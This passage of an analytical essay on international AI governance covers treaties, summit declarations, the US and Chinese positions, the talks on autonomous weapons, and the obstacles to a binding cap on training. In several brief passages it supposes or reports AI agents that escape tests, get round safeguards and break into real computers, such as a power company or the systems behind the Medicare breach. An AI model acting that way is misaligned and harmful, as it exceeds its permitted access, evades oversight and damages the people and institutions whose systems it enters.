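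The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU isn't a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. Canada, Israel and Japan have signed but not ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention doesn't seem to have enough ratifications yet. The US signed in 2024, under President Biden, but is unlikely to ratify while its government rejects global rules on AI.

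Even if it were in force, the convention would hardly affect frontier development. A party need not apply it to AI that protects its national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a frontier model would normally be exempt. An agent that broke out of a test and entered a foreign website might not be exempt, but that would matter only if the developer's home country had ratified the convention.

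Parties also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. So the convention is legally binding, but its obligations are vague and it has no penalties.

### More signatures, weaker texts

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the US, China and 26 other countries agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model that they couldn't keep below those levels. But each company sets its own levels, and nobody can penalise it for changing them.

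By the Paris summit of February 2025, the subject had shifted towards growth and access to AI. The US and Britain refused to sign a fairly vague statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A year later in Delhi, the US and 87 other countries signed a statement, but it was explicitly non-binding.

Between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, the number of countries signing the declarations roughly tripled, while the declarations committed them to less on catastrophic risk. Barrett's theory of treaties predicts this, because countries join more readily when joining requires little of them. The growing number of signatories is not progress towards a cap on training.

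In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in July 2026, with thousands of participants and about 1,600 written contributions, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. A meeting that size can't negotiate anything detailed. The panel may be more useful, because governments that accept the same account of the danger have one less thing to argue about. The UN's climate panel, set up in 1988 to do a similar job, helped produce a climate convention four years later, but the US still didn't ratify the Kyoto Protocol.

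### The Call for Control

The declaration that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 is more specific than the summit texts. The full version, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
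2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain levels of capability.

The word "mandatory" is odd in the call's request to companies, because only a government can make a test mandatory for all of them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call doesn't specify which levels of capability matter. The call also contains no request for anyone to slow down.

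Twenty-two leaders and officials from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed the call on frontier AI control at its launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The US, China, Britain and France had not endorsed it at that point. A day later the list had grown to 21 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

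Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. A body like the IAEA would need more than the proposal itself calls for. IAEA inspectors can enter a country's nuclear plants because that country has signed an agreement to let them in. The agency had much less to inspect until the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged most members to accept its checks. Without a treaty, an AI agency could write standards and hold meetings, but it would have no right to enter a data centre.

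On 9 November President Macron of France hosted a follow-up, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six other companies signed (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories set no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text is too weak.

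Only six countries signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had already endorsed the September call. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but neither the US nor China signed. The Paris Call therefore gained the support of some important AI companies, but not of either government that could bind most of the others.

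### Why the American government refuses

President Trump gave two reasons for rejecting a "globalist scheme" for AI at the General Assembly on 22 September. He said the US was "leading now over China by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) also quotes him refusing to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He still promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

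His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the Security Council a different reason the next day. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted bodies like the UN to share good practice so that each country could build its own expertise.

The argument about growth is the strongest of these. If advanced AI would bring enormous benefits, a cap on training would hold some of them back, and the US would lose more than anyone else. The argument about the lead depends on its size, and Finke's estimate of seven months is hardly "a lot", though it may look larger to a government that expects to stay ahead. Kratsios's argument is a good reason not to write detailed rules too early, but it is also a reason to be careful about building more of a technology that people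 don't understand. Most of the measures in the September call, such as independent evaluation and shared incident reports, would help governments understand AI.

In the same speech, Trump rejected global taxes and a global government, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). Nobody at the Security Council had proposed a global government for AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements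 that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Amodei's example would probably be easy to agree on, partly because it would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans its members from developing biological weapons by any means and requires them to stop people on their territory from doing so. An agreement requiring developers to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon would add more, but it would need to cover American companies, so the US would have to accept the kind of rule that Trump had just rejected.

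The next meeting of world leaders that could address AI is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but it seems unlikely to produce anything on it. The G20's foreign ministers couldn't agree on a joint text in October, so the US published its own statement, and the topics listed in The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* don't include AI. The US has also been trimming the summit's agenda to a few economic priorities, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to put AI at the centre of it, as its foreign secretary said in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

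### What China proposes

China's government speaks much more warmly about global governance. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. It wants the UN to be the main forum and poorer countries to get more access to AI. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders.

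However, these proposals would require very little of China. They would not cap training or let foreign inspectors enter Chinese data centres. Fu asked countries to "attach equal importance to development and security", and a government that gives development equal weight may well refuse a rule that slows development. The proposals also serve China's interests. Wider access to technology would weaken American controls on chips, and the US has less influence in a large UN forum, where every country has a voice, than in a group of its allies.

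China regulates AI at home, with rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. These rules show that the government can control its companies when it wants to. But most of the rules concern what people see and read, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on how capable its models may become.

Nobody has made China a serious offer, so it is hard to know how it would respond. A government that expects the US to refuse can praise global rules without expecting to be bound by them. The Soviet Union was in the same position when it replied to the Baruch Plan.

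### What the two powers have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, two days after Trump's speech at the UN. According to the White House, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI, and separately on a channel to calm serious incidents. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xi said at the meeting that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

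The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, an immediate call from the US would make China less likely to take the break-in for an attack. But OpenAI waited about a month before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, and a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. The channel would work much better if each country first made its own companies report incidents quickly.

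The United States and China agreed on one point of substance in November 2024, when Biden and Xi said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty, and neither side could check the other's compliance. Both gave up almost nothing by making it, because no sane government wants a computer to start a nuclear war without its approval. Trump has rejected a global scheme, but that does not rule out more statements of this kind or even a treaty between the two countries. He has objected to international bodies and to losing the American lead. A deal with China that preserved the lead would meet both objections, but China would have little reason to sign it.

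### The talks on killer robots

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. States have discussed rules for them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. These talks are the longest-running attempt so far to write binding rules for any use of AI.

Proposals for binding rules on autonomous weapons had a good deal of support. By 2021, 68 states were asking for a legal instrument, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. In 2023, more than 160 backed a UN resolution on the dangers of these weapons, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. Brazil, Mexico, Austria and four other countries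 proposed starting negotiations on one before the meeting in Geneva this November.

On 21 November, countries at the meeting agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists mainly blamed Russia, but also the US. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, though she admitted that the glass could be seen as half empty.

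The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can stop a text. Let sᵢ be the strongest text that state i would accept, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban). The strongest text that can pass is then

S = min(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₂₈)

which is the formula for a weakest-link good. Suppose that 100 states would accept a complete ban, 20 would go as far as 6, and 8 only as far as 2. Consensus produces a 2. If a two-thirds majority were enough, 86 states could adopt the complete ban.

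The other 42 countries wouldn't have to join it, though, and they would probably include the ones that make the weapons. Binding the makers therefore requires accepting a weak text. This tradeoff is an argument for the consensus rule, which exists because the major military powers would not have joined a convention in which other members could outvote them.

States have got round consensus rules before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3. Canada and other countries gave up on banning landmines through the conventional weapons talks and wrote their own treaty in 1997. More than 160 states joined, and many armies outside the treaty also used fewer mines. But the US, Russia, China and India never joined, and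 by early 2026 five European countries near Russia had left because they wanted mines for defence.

In 2021, campaigners already wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons modelled on the landmine treaty, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Such a treaty might do some good, because a ban can make a weapon disreputable even in countries that reject it. This approach would do much less for frontier AI, because a ban on superintelligence among the signatories of the September call would bind almost nobody who is close to building it.

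In some ways, the Geneva talks should also have been easier than talks on frontier AI. Governments buy autonomous weapons themselves, so they don't have to control a private industry first. They have had more than a decade to prepare, and most of them want a treaty. But other differences made the talks harder. While they were under way, both sides in a war were using more and more autonomous drones, and a soldier can switch a drone from human to autonomous control by changing its software, which no inspector could detect afterwards.

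### Which obstacles matter most?

Rivalry is the best-supported explanation. Trump himself cited the US lead over China as a reason to refuse, and he had no need to make that reason up. In Geneva, the resistance came mainly from countries that develop the weapons under discussion. The US has also signed when it gave up no advantage by doing so, as in Delhi, so its government isn't opposed to every joint text.

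Disagreement about the risk comes next, but it is difficult to separate from interest. Suppose that a cap on training would halve the chance of a catastrophe. Let r be the chance a government expects without the cap, L what it would lose in a catastrophe, and g the growth it would give up under the cap. The cap is worthwhile to that government when

r × L / 2 > g

If L is 100 and g is 5, the government would want the cap only if it put the risk above 10%. A country with no frontier companies might give up only 1, so it would want the cap if it put the risk above 2%. If both governments put the risk at 5%, only the second would want the cap. Most of the countries behind the September call have no frontier developer, so their signatures don't prove that they are more worried than the US. Beliefs about the risk still matter, because a government that put it at 50% would want the cap in either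 position, provided its rivals kept to it.

Verification has been a smaller obstacle than the history of arms control might suggest, given how many of those negotiations ended over fear of inspectors. It isn't the basis for the American refusal. No talks on frontier AI have got far enough for anyone to demand an inspection, so concerns about hidden computing clusters and stolen secrets can't be what stopped them. Those concerns would become the main difficulty as soon as both governments wanted a deal.

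Dual use makes the other problems worse. A model that can design a drug may also be able to design a toxin, and an inspector can't tell from the hardware which the owner intends. Stern noted that in the 2021 weapons talks, states were unsure how broad any limits should be because AI has both military and civilian uses. But dual use didn't prevent the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it alone is unlikely to explain why there is no binding agreement on AI.

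Slow diplomacy doesn't explain why the leading powers haven't started negotiating a binding AI agreement, although it is the explanation diplomats favour. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said in Geneva, according to AP. He is right, but states can negotiate quickly when their leaders want to. In July 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it was in force by October. They had eight years of earlier talks to build on, and they left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Even if the leading powers wanted an AI agreement, slow diplomacy would weaken it, since a cap could be out of date before it took effect.

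#### Do the companies stand in the way?

Chesterman's review of Maas's book makes the strongest case for blaming private control. Maas treats the design of AI governance as something people can still choose. Chesterman replies that there is no architect to choose it, because companies make the decisions and institutions mostly react.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He argues that a worldwide treaty would take years, during which the companies could carry on. He wants the EU and the US to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and thinks that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness.

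Chesterman accurately describes who makes the day-to-day decisions, but private control explains the lack of a treaty less well than the other five obstacles do. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the Security Council to ask for international standards, and the American government said no. In June, that government issued an order to keep foreigners away from Anthropic's best models, and the company complied. Companies may still influence what governments want. Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended the White House dinner for Xi, which shows that they have access to the president but not how they use it.

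States already have many overlapping institutions for AI, as the table of existing agreements shows, but none has authority over the training of a frontier model. Adding another like them would not change that, so Maas's preference for several overlapping institutions seems less persuasive.

#### What could remove them?

| Obstacle | A crisis | Better verification | A change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
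| Rivalry | Could ease it or make it worse | Would help a lot, by letting each side see what the other is doing | Might help, but one new leader can't end it |
| Disagreement about the risk | Most likely to remove it | Little effect | Would help if the new leaders were more worried |
| Difficult verification | Would bring money and urgency, but no new methods at first | Would remove it | Little effect |
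| Dual use | Little effect | Would help if inspectors could tell one use from another | Little effect |
| Speed | Would help for a short time | Would help if the methods were ready in advance | Little effect |
| Private control | Would give governments a reason to use the powers they have | Little effect | Would help |

Small crises have already had some effect. The leaders behind the September call launched it about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and mentioned AI systems that had got round safeguards and broken into real computers. Australia's prime minister endorsed it two days after his office heard about the Medicare breach. But these incidents led only to a declaration, and a larger crisis might not lead to a treaty. The test ban of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, which gave both sides the same fear. If an AI agent from one country shut down hospitals in a rival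 country, the victim might blame its rival instead of the technology and speed up its own AI development.

Better verification is the only one of the three that people can work on without waiting for events. Engineers can build tamper-resistant chips, and governments can practise inspections on their own companies, even with no treaty in prospect. This work would help a government that would prefer to stop but can't rely on the other side, though it wouldn't persuade one that wants to win the race. It would also give negotiators something ready to use after a crisis.

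A change of government in Washington could matter, but less than critics of Trump may hope. In December 2021, under Biden, the US opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and said it preferred a non-binding text. The Biden administration did sign the Council of Europe's convention, which would require little of American companies. The next president takes office in January 2029, and a treaty would then need 67 votes in the Senate if every senator were present. A president can make an agreement with China without the Senate's approval, but a successor could usually withdraw just as easily.
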